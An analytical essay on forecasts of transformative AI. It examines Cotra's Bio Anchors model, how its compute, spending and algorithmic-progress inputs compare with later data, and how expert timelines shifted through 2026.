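Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast compute per dollar, the largest training budget and algorithmic progress separately, then multiplied the three in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). The report, usually called Bio Anchors, compares the result with compute thresholds drawn from the brain, the genome and evolution. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report gives a 10% chance that a developer can afford to train such a system by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

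Most forecasters now expect transformative AI sooner. Cotra was nearly right about how much compute the largest training run would use in 2025, but she expected algorithms to improve far more slowly than they seem to have.

### Thresholds from biology

Cotra starts from Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. Engineered systems often use resources less efficiently than living ones, so she assumes that a transformative model needs ten times as much, or 10^16. A model built like the neural networks of 2020 and running at that speed would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The compute needed to train it is

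training compute = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. *H* is the effective horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change improved the model. *N* is the number of horizons of experience the model needs for training, which rises with its number of parameters.

A model that answers customer service calls can get feedback within a call, so its horizon is minutes at most. A model learning to run a company might need years of experience for each lesson. With a horizon of 30 seconds and one horizon of practice per parameter, training takes 10^16 × 30 × 3 × 10^14, or about 10^32 FLOP. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and split this estimate into three. Three other thresholds are based on the computing a brain does over a lifetime, the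 computing all animals' nervous systems did during evolution, and the computing needed to train a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Threshold | Median FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon, 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
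| Long horizon, 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The medians come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), and the weights come from *Biological Anchors* (2022), blogger Scott Alexander's explanation of the report on Astral Codex Ten. Epoch AI lists the weights for short and long horizons the other way round. The evolution figure multiplies the 10^16 seconds that nervous systems have existed by 10^20 animals alive at any moment and by 10^5 FLOP/s per animal, a rate that treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm.

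### Three growth rates and their limits

The other half of the report forecasts what developers can afford.

| Input | Starting value | Growth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 10^17 FLOP in 2020, 4 × 10^17 in 2025 | Doubles every 2.5 years (1.32× a year) | 10^24 FLOP per dollar |
| Largest training budget | $1 million in 2020, $1 billion in 2025 | 4× a year to 2025, then doubles every 2 years (1.41×) | 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which grows 3% a year |
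| Algorithmic progress | 2020 methods | Threshold halves every 2 to 3 years (1.26× to 1.41×) | 10-fold to 100,000-fold, depending on the threshold |

Each factor grows more slowly as it approaches its limit. The $1 million is roughly what DeepMind spent to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra based the spending limit on projects such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which cost around 0.5% of US GDP at their height, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*. She set the limit at twice that share because AI would be worth more.

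The first two rows imply that training compute grows 5.3× a year until 2025 and 1.9× a year afterward. Cotra expected spending to surge briefly, then climb more slowly for a long time. Combining these forecasts with the thresholds gives a probability of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded her own median to 2050. When she posted the report for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux."

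### The inputs against the outcome

Grok 4 gives a simple check on the forecasts for 2025.

| | Forecast for 2025 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | $500 million |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 10^18 |
| Training compute | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

The budget forecast was twice the actual budget, and the forecast of compute per dollar was less than half the actual value, so the errors almost cancelled. This is still impressive for a forecast that expected budgets to grow a thousandfold in five years. Cotra's doubling time for compute per dollar also matches Epoch AI's older price series, although the current series shows faster improvement.

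Alexander returned to the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He took his figures from a report card by John Crox, which used Epoch AI's data to check a later version of the model. He also found Cotra's estimates of spending and price close. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when Epoch AI's figure was 200%. Growth of 30% a year makes algorithms about 4 times as efficient after five years, while growth of 200% a year, which is a tripling, makes them 243 times as efficient.

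His verdict on spending applies only to the years up to 2025. After that, Cotra assumes that the largest budget doubles every two years, rising from $1 billion to under $6 billion in 2030 and reaching the 1% limit in the early 2040s. If spending keeps growing at the rates measured so far, the largest run in mid-2030 would cost $40 billion to $260 billion. Unless budgets stall soon, her spending forecast will also turn out much too low.

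### How one study of image classifiers set the rate

Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any of the others. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI.

Hernandez and Brown trained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the program that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and counted the FLOP this took. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet. Across all six, the computing needed halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7× a year.

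Cotra then slowed this rate to a halving every two to three years. Image classification has a clear benchmark that many researchers can work on directly, whereas nobody can measure progress toward a transformative model until someone has trained one. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" here and that some readers would prefer to adjust the rate in the other direction.

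On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the gap between 1.3× and 3× comes from the study's figure being 1.7× rather than 3×, and the other 30% comes from Cotra's adjustment.

Alexander blames the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the simple ways to save compute, while frontier models still had plenty of room to improve. Estimates for image classifiers also vary with the method. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* fitted a statistical model to a hundred computer vision systems and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or 2.5× a year. Its 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which includes both Hernandez and Brown's estimate and the fast end of Cotra's range.

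The 3× a year is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each word, saved 2× to 3×. Five other well-known changes together saved less than 1.5×, and the post adds another 2× for tricks that the paper behind that estimate left out. These multiply to at most 9×, which progress of 3× a year would reach in two years. The list leaves out better training data and several larger changes, so it does not refute the higher rate, but it does make 3× less certain than Alexander's comparison suggests. He is probably right that Cotra's rate was too low, but it is less clear that he is right about how much.

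### Why the published multiples differ

Writers who break AI progress into yearly multiples often give different numbers for what sounds like the same quantity. In this table, "real compute" means training compute before any adjustment for algorithms.

| Version | Real compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs, 2020–2025 | 5.3× | 1.3× | 6.8× |
| Cotra's inputs, after 2025 | 1.9× | 1.3× | 2.4× |
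| Cotra's expectation, according to Alexander | 2.8× (implied) | 1.3× | 3.6× |
| Observed, according to Alexander | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× |
| Genewein and colleagues | 3.75× | 3× | 11.25× |
| Epoch AI's dashboard, with 3× for algorithms | 5× | 3× | 15× |

Alexander uses 3.6× both for the observed growth of real compute and for the growth of effective compute that Cotra expected. A reader who confuses real compute with effective compute could conclude that she was exactly right. Her forecast also has no single growth multiple, because its growth rate falls by almost two thirds in 2025.

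The length of training runs causes another mismatch. Alexander lists it as a separate factor, alongside spending and price, and says Cotra ignored it. Listing it separately is reasonable under his definition of spending, which is the money that companies put into chips and data centers. But Cotra's budget is the cost of one final run, which already rises when the run lasts longer, so a separate factor for run length would count it twice.

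Run length also accounts for the gap between 3.55× in *Slowdown After 2028* and 5× on Epoch AI's dashboard. The 3.55× figure is the yearly growth in the speed of OpenAI's training systems. If runs also get 1.4× longer each year, the compute of a run grows 5×. Run length can't explain why Alexander's figure is only 3.6×, because that figure is supposed to include it. The reason may be that Crox's figures draw partly on projections of what companies will do over the next few years, and those projections show slower growth.

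Published estimates of spending growth also vary. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* gives one estimate of 0.49 powers of ten a year up to mid-2022, or 3.1× a year, which is between the 2.4× and 3.5× that Epoch AI published later. These differences have little effect compared with the error in Cotra's algorithmic rate. A million-fold increase in effective compute takes 5.8 years at Alexander's observed rate and 5.1 years at the dashboard's.

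### What superforecasters put into the model

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts predicted catastrophic risks and related trends. Some questions matched inputs to Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) ran the superforecasters' median answers through that model without changing its thresholds.

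| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 for 2025, revised in 2022 to 3.8 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^17 for 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Largest training budget | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that budget to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
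| Chance that the compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | About 2090 |

(Hadshar's 2.5 years for spending allows for slower growth after 2040, while Cotra's rate at the start of the period is a doubling every two years.)

The slower growth of spending delayed the date most, followed by the slower fall in prices. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but this offset little of the delay. Their budget doubles every 8.4 years, which is growth of only 9% a year, so their version of Bio Anchors is close to a fixed-budget forecast. The thresholds were the same in both versions, and the forty-year difference came from assumptions about money and hardware.

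The forecasters' spending projection soon proved too low. It started at $35 million and doubled every 8.4 years, so the largest training run of 2050 would cost about $300 million. OpenAI probably spent more than that on GPT-4.5 in 2024. According to Hadshar, many of the forecasters had estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor, whereas Cotra asked how much companies would eventually be willing to pay.

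The superforecasters also did badly on compute per dollar. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the current value was already above 1.5 × 10^18, the top of the superforecasters' 90% interval for 2024. Some had used old data, so they predicted that the lowest future price would be higher than the price at the time. Hadshar adds that the question was about retail prices, while Cotra's revised figure assumed that large companies pay a half to a third as much. Even so, the revised figure was bound to come closer to Epoch AI's estimate.

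Grok 4's 10^18 FLOP per dollar is based on the full cost of the run, including servers and energy, while the tournament asked about the price of a processor. The figure therefore doesn't reverse this result, even though it is much closer to the superforecasters' 7 × 10^17 than to Cotra's revised 3.8 × 10^18.

The tournament's forecasters did not believe the model either. With their inputs, it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median direct forecast was 3.75%, for a question that defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows more than 15%. They gave 13% for AI that can cheaply replace human labor.

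### A million-fold gap in effective compute

The superforecasters' dates depended mostly on spending, while Cotra erred mostly on algorithms. To compare the two factors, suppose a capability needs a million times today's effective compute. The table applies the first section's effective-compute formula at different yearly growth rates.

| Case | Real compute | Algorithms | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
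| Observed rates | 3.6× | 3× | 5.8 |
| Budget frozen, so that only price improves | 1.4× | 3× | 9.6 |
| Algorithmic progress misjudged | 3.6× | 1.3× | 9.0 |
| Both | 1.4× | 1.3× | 23.1 |

Freezing the budget adds 3.8 years to the forecast, and using Cotra's rate for algorithms adds 3.2. The delays are similar because the two changes remove similar amounts of growth. A frozen budget divides the yearly growth factor by 2.6 (3.6 / 1.4), and the lower algorithmic rate divides it by 2.3 (3 / 1.3). In this example, choosing the wrong measure of compute shifts the forecast about as much as misjudging algorithms. Making both errors adds 17 years, because each leaves less growth to make up for the other.

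The similarity holds only if neither factor reaches a limit. Cotra limited algorithmic progress to between 10-fold and 100,000-fold. With a limit of 1,000-fold, the middle of that range, the frozen-budget case would need a further 1,000-fold gain from falling prices, and the wait would more than double to 20.5 years. The observed case would not change, because algorithms improve less than 1,000-fold in 5.8 years.

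Spending can also reach a limit, so a forecaster starting now could not rely on it to make up for slow algorithms as easily as one starting in 2020. If algorithms improve slowly, keeping the wait to nine years requires spending to grow about 4,700-fold. Starting from the $2 million that GPT-3 cost in 2020, that growth gives a training run of about $9 billion, which is plausible. Starting from Grok 4's $500 million, it gives $2.3 trillion, ten times the $233 billion that Epoch AI gives for 1% of US GDP in 2021.

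Cotra's model did not show how much its forecast depended on the rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, thought the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for inputs such as this rate. A range of rates would have put more probability on early dates. Alexander's own test in 2022 did not isolate the rate's effect either, because he sped up algorithmic progress while also slowing the fall in prices, cutting the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP and changing the weights. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and a reader could have taken this to mean that no single input mattered much.

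### Do the biological thresholds carry any information?

The thresholds attracted more criticism than the growth rates. In 2022 Alexander illustrated the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will travel through space. Because the moon travels through space, the scientist measures it and predicts spaceships once shipyards can build something that large. The amount of computing done by a brain, or by worms over half a billion years, may have just as little to do with what engineers need. The same objection applies to the genome threshold, since the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times as large as ours. The six medians also span thirteen powers of ten, so they exclude very little.

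Alexander replied in 2026 that the strange thresholds made little difference because the highest and lowest cancel out, leaving an average near the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. Using that threshold alone barely changes the forecast. He also argued that differences between horizons are small compared with the twelve powers of ten the forecast has to cross, and that growth rates matter much more.

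The table below uses a simplified calculation to show how far this is true. The middle column uses Cotra's compute for 2025 and her later growth rates. The last column starts from Grok 4's compute and uses Alexander's observed rates. Both columns count algorithmic progress from 2020 and ignore all limits.

| Threshold | Crossed at Cotra's rates | Crossed at observed rates |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | Already |
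| Short horizon | 2038 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2040 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 2051 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2061 | 2037 |

Five of the six dates in the middle column are earlier than Cotra's overall median of 2052. Her full model gives later dates because it also slows growth near the limits and assigns a 10% probability to thresholds above all six. The last two dates in the final column would require budgets well above 1% of GDP.

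Going from a short horizon to a long one adds five years at the observed rates and thirteen at Cotra's. Thirteen years is almost as much as the fourteen-year difference between the two columns for a medium horizon. The thresholds therefore look unimportant now partly because effective compute grew so fast, but in 2020 the choice between them mattered to a reader who accepted Cotra's growth rates.

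In the same calculation, the algorithmic rate accounts for the larger error, but Cotra's expected slowdown in spending also made her date several years later. For the medium horizon, correcting only the algorithmic rate moves the date from 2044 to 2032, and correcting only the growth of real compute after 2025 moves it to 2036.

Alexander's point about cancellation holds for the median, but it is weaker as a defense of the method. An estimate does not become more reliable because two worse ones happen to lie on either side of it. The worse estimates also widen the distribution, which changes the chance of very early or very late dates even when the median stays the same. Alexander concedes that the good result may have been luck.

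He also uses METR's time horizons to rule out the short-horizon threshold, because models can already do tasks that take people hours. This confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience a model needs for each lesson in training. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word, with almost immediate feedback, can now do hours of work. This is evidence that training on short horizons achieves more than Cotra feared, which favors the lower thresholds.

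In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the specific criticisms but values the method for the limits it sets. The evolution threshold, for instance, can serve as a rough upper bound on the compute needed, for anyone who thinks that engineers can search more efficiently than natural selection did. Turning that bound into a latest plausible date still requires the same forecasts of spending, price and algorithms.

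## How expert timelines moved, and what moved them

Between 2020 and late 2026, prominent forecasts of advanced AI moved earlier by a decade or more. They moved because forecasters lowered their estimates of how much compute AI requires, picked milestones that AI could reach sooner, or raised growth rates that combine spending with algorithms. Choosing a different measure of compute was rarely the reason. By February 2026, Astral Codex Ten described a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible and put the range of current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

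### Counting attempts at AI

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, tested how the choice of measure affects a forecast. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

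Davidson treats each unit of effort as an attempt that might have produced AGI. Every failure lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed. In his central case, an attempt is a calendar year and the first one has a 1 in 300 chance. After *n* failed years, the chance of success within another *m* years is

*m* / (299 + *n* + *m*)

With 65 failures from 1956 to 2020 and 16 more years to 2036, this gives 16/380, or about 4%.

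An attempt can also be defined as a fixed percentage increase in the total work AI researchers have done, or in the compute used to develop the largest AI system. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain unusually many attempts.

| What counts as an attempt | AGI by 2036, low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
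| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Switching from years to compute nearly quadruples the central estimate, but part of the increase comes from a later starting point. For compute, Davidson gives half the weight to a start when people could first afford the computing needed to run a human brain, so the decades of failure before then hardly count. With the 1956 start alone, the compute estimate is about 12%.

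The compute estimate also depends on the budget. It is 11% if spending on the largest system reaches $100 million by 2036 and 20% if it reaches $100 billion, and Davidson weights the two equally. One of the methods behind these averages considers the range of compute between running a brain and repeating evolution, and assigns a 4% chance to each power of ten in that range being the amount AGI needs. A budget 1,000 times larger covers three more powers of ten, which raises that method's estimate from 15% to 29%, after allowing for the amounts that past failures have ruled out.

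Training Grok 4 cost five times the lower budget by 2025, and at the growth rates measured so far, the largest training run would reach the higher budget between 2029 and 2031. Unless budgets stall, Davidson's 20% better reflects what his compute method implies.

His overall estimate was 8%, after combining the three kinds of attempt and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The chance he gave the first attempt mattered more than the measure he chose. Changing that chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 moves the calendar-year estimate from 1% to 9%, and no data on computing can show what it should be.

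### Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She still multiplied spending, price and algorithms, so her measure of compute stayed the same.

The change she ranked first was an easier milestone. When she wrote Bio Anchors, she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because those systems could then develop the remaining abilities. If people needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, automated researchers who worked ten times as fast would need one.

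The easier milestone also lowered Cotra's estimate of the compute required. She had expected that a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which might take training with long horizons. A model that only had to speed up AI research would not need this ability. She therefore gave more weight to short horizons, and to the possibility that scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain would be enough.

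She changed her forecast of available compute in two ways. She expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in research on chips and algorithms, so that both would improve faster than their past trends. She also found that she had underestimated compute per dollar in 2020 by a factor of almost ten. That correction raises the starting point but not the growth rate. Her original inputs imply that effective compute grows 2.4× a year after 2025, so a factor of ten accounts for about two and a half of the ten years.

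One discovery pushed Cotra's date later, because it showed that a model of a given size should train on more data than researchers had thought. Training this way is more efficient overall, but Cotra takes the size of her model from the brain, so more data for that size raised her threshold. A forecaster who had fixed the level of performance instead would have moved to an earlier date after the same discovery.

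Spending still shaped Cotra's probabilities from year to year. They imply almost a 4% chance of transformative AI arriving in each year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1% a year in the 2040s. When readers questioned the drop, she replied that the spending boom could not last without transformative AI, and that the cumulative probability would rise more slowly once spending growth slowed. She was less sure about the timing.

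### Davidson's takeoff model and its 2025 rerun

Davidson had helped develop the argument about investment, and in 2023 he built it into a model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing some of the economy's work to doing all of it. Cotra's original model sets the path of spending in advance, whereas in Davidson's model companies invest more once AI becomes visibly valuable. AI systems in his model also do a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms. Both effects make effective compute grow faster as AI improves.

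In his model, Davidson assumed that automating the whole economy takes a training run of about 10^36 effective FLOP. He also assumed that automating 20% of tasks takes 100 times as much effective compute as automating 1%, and that automating all of them takes 10,000 times as much as automating 20%. With his settings, the model has full automation arriving around 2040.

A 2025 rerun of the model changed the growth rates and the threshold separately, then together, so it comes closest to a controlled comparison of what moves a timeline.

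| What changed | Growth of effective compute | Threshold, effective FLOP | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 2.5× a year | 10^36 | 2040 |
| Growth rates | About 12× a year | 10^36 | Late 2034 |
| Threshold | About 2.5× a year | 2 × 10^32 | 2032 |
| Both | About 12× a year | 2 × 10^32 | Late 2028 |

The growth rates came from Epoch AI's measurements, combined with cautious assumptions. The new threshold came from a judgment that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. If those systems used about 10^27 effective FLOP, then under Davidson's assumptions, full automation would need about 200,000 times as much.

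Nobody has measured the 2.5%. The best support for it was a METR test in which the leading models of late 2024 did about as well as human researchers when both had around four hours. But changing the percentage doesn't move the date much. An estimate of 1% would raise the threshold by a factor of 2.5, which growth of 12× a year would make up in under five months. An error in Davidson's assumed gap between partial and full automation could move the date much more.

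Faster growth shortens the timeline by between five and six years at the old threshold but only three or four at the new one, because reaching the new one requires less additional compute. Each change's share of the twelve-year shift therefore depends on which is applied first. Averaged over both orders, growth accounts for about 40% of the shift and the threshold for about 60%.

That 40% combines the effects of spending and algorithms. The new rate of 12× is the product of about 4× for training compute, including 2.5× from spending, and 3× for algorithms. Davidson's original rate is close to the 2.4× that Cotra's inputs imply after 2025, so substituting her inputs for his gives a rough split. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about half of the increase in growth, spending for a little over a third, and compute per dollar for the rest. Faster spending would explain less than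 two of the twelve years.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that updating Davidson's model gives a similar result, with medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. It also reports a date of 2034 from *GATE*, which models automation in much the same way.

### Replacing the brain with measured task length

The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, bases its threshold on tests of AI instead of on biology. Its forecasts have moved both earlier and later. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later. The median forecast of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 by July, after the team corrected its model.

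In December 2025 the group published a new model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group estimates what METR time horizon this AI would have, then extends the relationship between time horizons and effective compute to find how much effective compute it requires.

This model gave 2032, while the earlier model gave 2027 or 2028 for a similar milestone. Most of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The forecasters said that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did. Lifland's own distribution ranged from a 10% chance by mid-2027 to a 90% chance by 2085, with a median of mid-2032.

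Training compute still matters in the model, although software contributes most of the progress in most simulations. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and the supply of it becomes the bottleneck once AI writes all the code. The forecasters expect limits on chips, investment and energy to slow the growth of compute, so their forecast dates are later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%. Continuing at 65% would put the scenario's takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute to delay it further.

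In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The estimated doubling time of time horizons had fallen from 5.5 months to 4, and the time horizon required from three years to one. Under simple exponential growth, the lower requirement saves 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months, which is up to half of the shift. Faster growth probably explains the rest.

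By August the group had grown dissatisfied with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, note that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the threshold, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. They preferred the second, which extrapolates the growth in that speed-up to the level expected of an Automated Coder, but changing how they measured ability barely changed their forecast dates.

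### The November 2026 update

The dates changed far more in November, because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by then at less than 4%.

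They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. A company would choose such an AI over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
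|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's runs that match the 1.7× estimate | February 2027 |

The first four methods extend trends in what AI can do or how much it helps. They have no separate term for compute, so they assume that whatever produced the trends will continue. A shortage of chips would affect these forecasts only after progress had slowed. The full model includes compute, but the February date depends heavily on a single estimate from one month. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2× in May 2026, the date moved later.

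In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that growing compute may explain part of the speed-up. METR found that faster growth in training compute was not a large part of the explanation, but it did not rule out compute for experiments, which companies have good reason to buy more of when their researchers become more productive. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that if experimental compute had grown at twice its trend rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. That would be almost a third of the doubling METR found, on a logarithmic scale. However, he has no measurement of the extra compute and infers it from incentives.

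Tadepalli also doubts that AI had made Anthropic's researchers seven times faster, the figure he had used earlier to explain METR's result. In the same model, a sevenfold speed-up would mean that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. In a survey by OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up only 40% of the team's staff to have the latest AI rather than GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of 1.3×. This is a useful warning about self-reports, but GPT-5.2 already helped researchers, and the survey covered a different company. The total speed-up from AI at Anthropic is probably well above 1.3×.

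Timelines also depend on the milestone. METR studied AI that automates AI research, so its findings are limited evidence of how soon such systems could master other work. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines often expect the delay to come in that other work, for example because data on other jobs is hard to collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and expects systems that can do all digital work to follow quickly.

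### Why an expert panel's median is 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These dates are for a harder milestone than an AI that replaces AI researchers. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labor. It must also be for sale, so a powerful system that a company keeps for its own research would not count. Each date is when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it appears.

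The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Combining the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and an overall median in the late 2050s. The AI Futures Project's dates instead assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Expert answers can shift by decades depending on how AGI is defined. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. But different definitions can't explain the whole gap between the panel's forecast and the November update. The panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of its AGI by 2039. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. That milestone is similar in scope to the panel's, but it lacks the conditions on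 price and sale.

The panel also expected slower progress on tests that both groups use. Its median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how fast AI is improving, and new results during the survey supported the faster view. The panel could not consider METR's assessment of Anthropic, which came six months after it answered.

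### How much the choice of measure explains

Since 2020 these forecasters have mostly kept the same measure of compute while changing other things:

| Revision | Change in date | Measure of compute | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | 2050 to 2040 | Same | Easier milestone, lower threshold, more compute per dollar |
| Rerun of Davidson's model, 2025 | 2040 to late 2028 | Same | Lower threshold, faster growth of compute and algorithms |
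| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | 2027–28 to 2032 | Same | Less speed-up from AI in research |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Same | Faster growth and a lower threshold, both in time horizons |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | About 2029 or later to 2027 | Same in the full model, none in simpler methods | More speed-up from AI in research |

Cotra had already switched from a fixed budget to a growing one in 2020, so that change explains none of these moves. The growth rate of spending explains a little, perhaps a seventh of the shift in the 2025 rerun. Later revisions depended mainly on tests of AI and reports of its effect on research.

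The choice of measure explains more of the disagreement between forecasters at a given time than of the change in their timelines. The superforecasters' version of Bio Anchors gives a date forty years later than Cotra's because it assumes slower growth in spending and compute per dollar. In Davidson's 2021 report, using compute instead of calendar years roughly tripled the probability of AGI, even with the same starting date.

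Budget growth matters less when the threshold is lower and algorithmic progress is faster. Holding the budget constant in the rerun would reduce growth in effective compute from 12× to about 4.8× a year. If we ignore feedback from AI research, this would add almost five years to the wait for 10^36 effective FLOP but less than three to the wait for 2 × 10^32. A forecaster who believes that AI is already close to automating research therefore has less reason to care how long training budgets can grow.

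### Did forecasters follow prevailing opinion?

A reader of Alexander's review of Bio Anchors suggested another explanation, that forecasters changed their inputs to fit the dates that people around them found reasonable. Alexander had blamed the late date mainly on the model's assumed rate of algorithmic progress, yet none of the changes in Cotra's 2022 revision simply raised that rate. If she could reach 2040 by adjusting other inputs, the model may have been flexible enough to support almost any date. Another forecaster recalls adjusting the inputs in Cotra's original spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030.

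Cotra herself worried that social pressure could bias her forecast in either direction. A large revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to move too little. But most of her friends and colleagues expected AI soon, and she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early. One commenter on the revision noticed that people with very different arguments about AI tended to name similar years.

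Similar dates are weak evidence of conformity, because forecasters also see the same new models and test results. Averages can also move when different people answer, as *a visualization of changing agi timelines* (2026) points out. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by comparing the answers that the same 264 experts and superforecasters gave in mid-2025 and spring 2026. On a ten-level scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, the experts' average rose by 0.2 levels. Opinion on this broader panel moved much less than the dates of the best-known forecasters.

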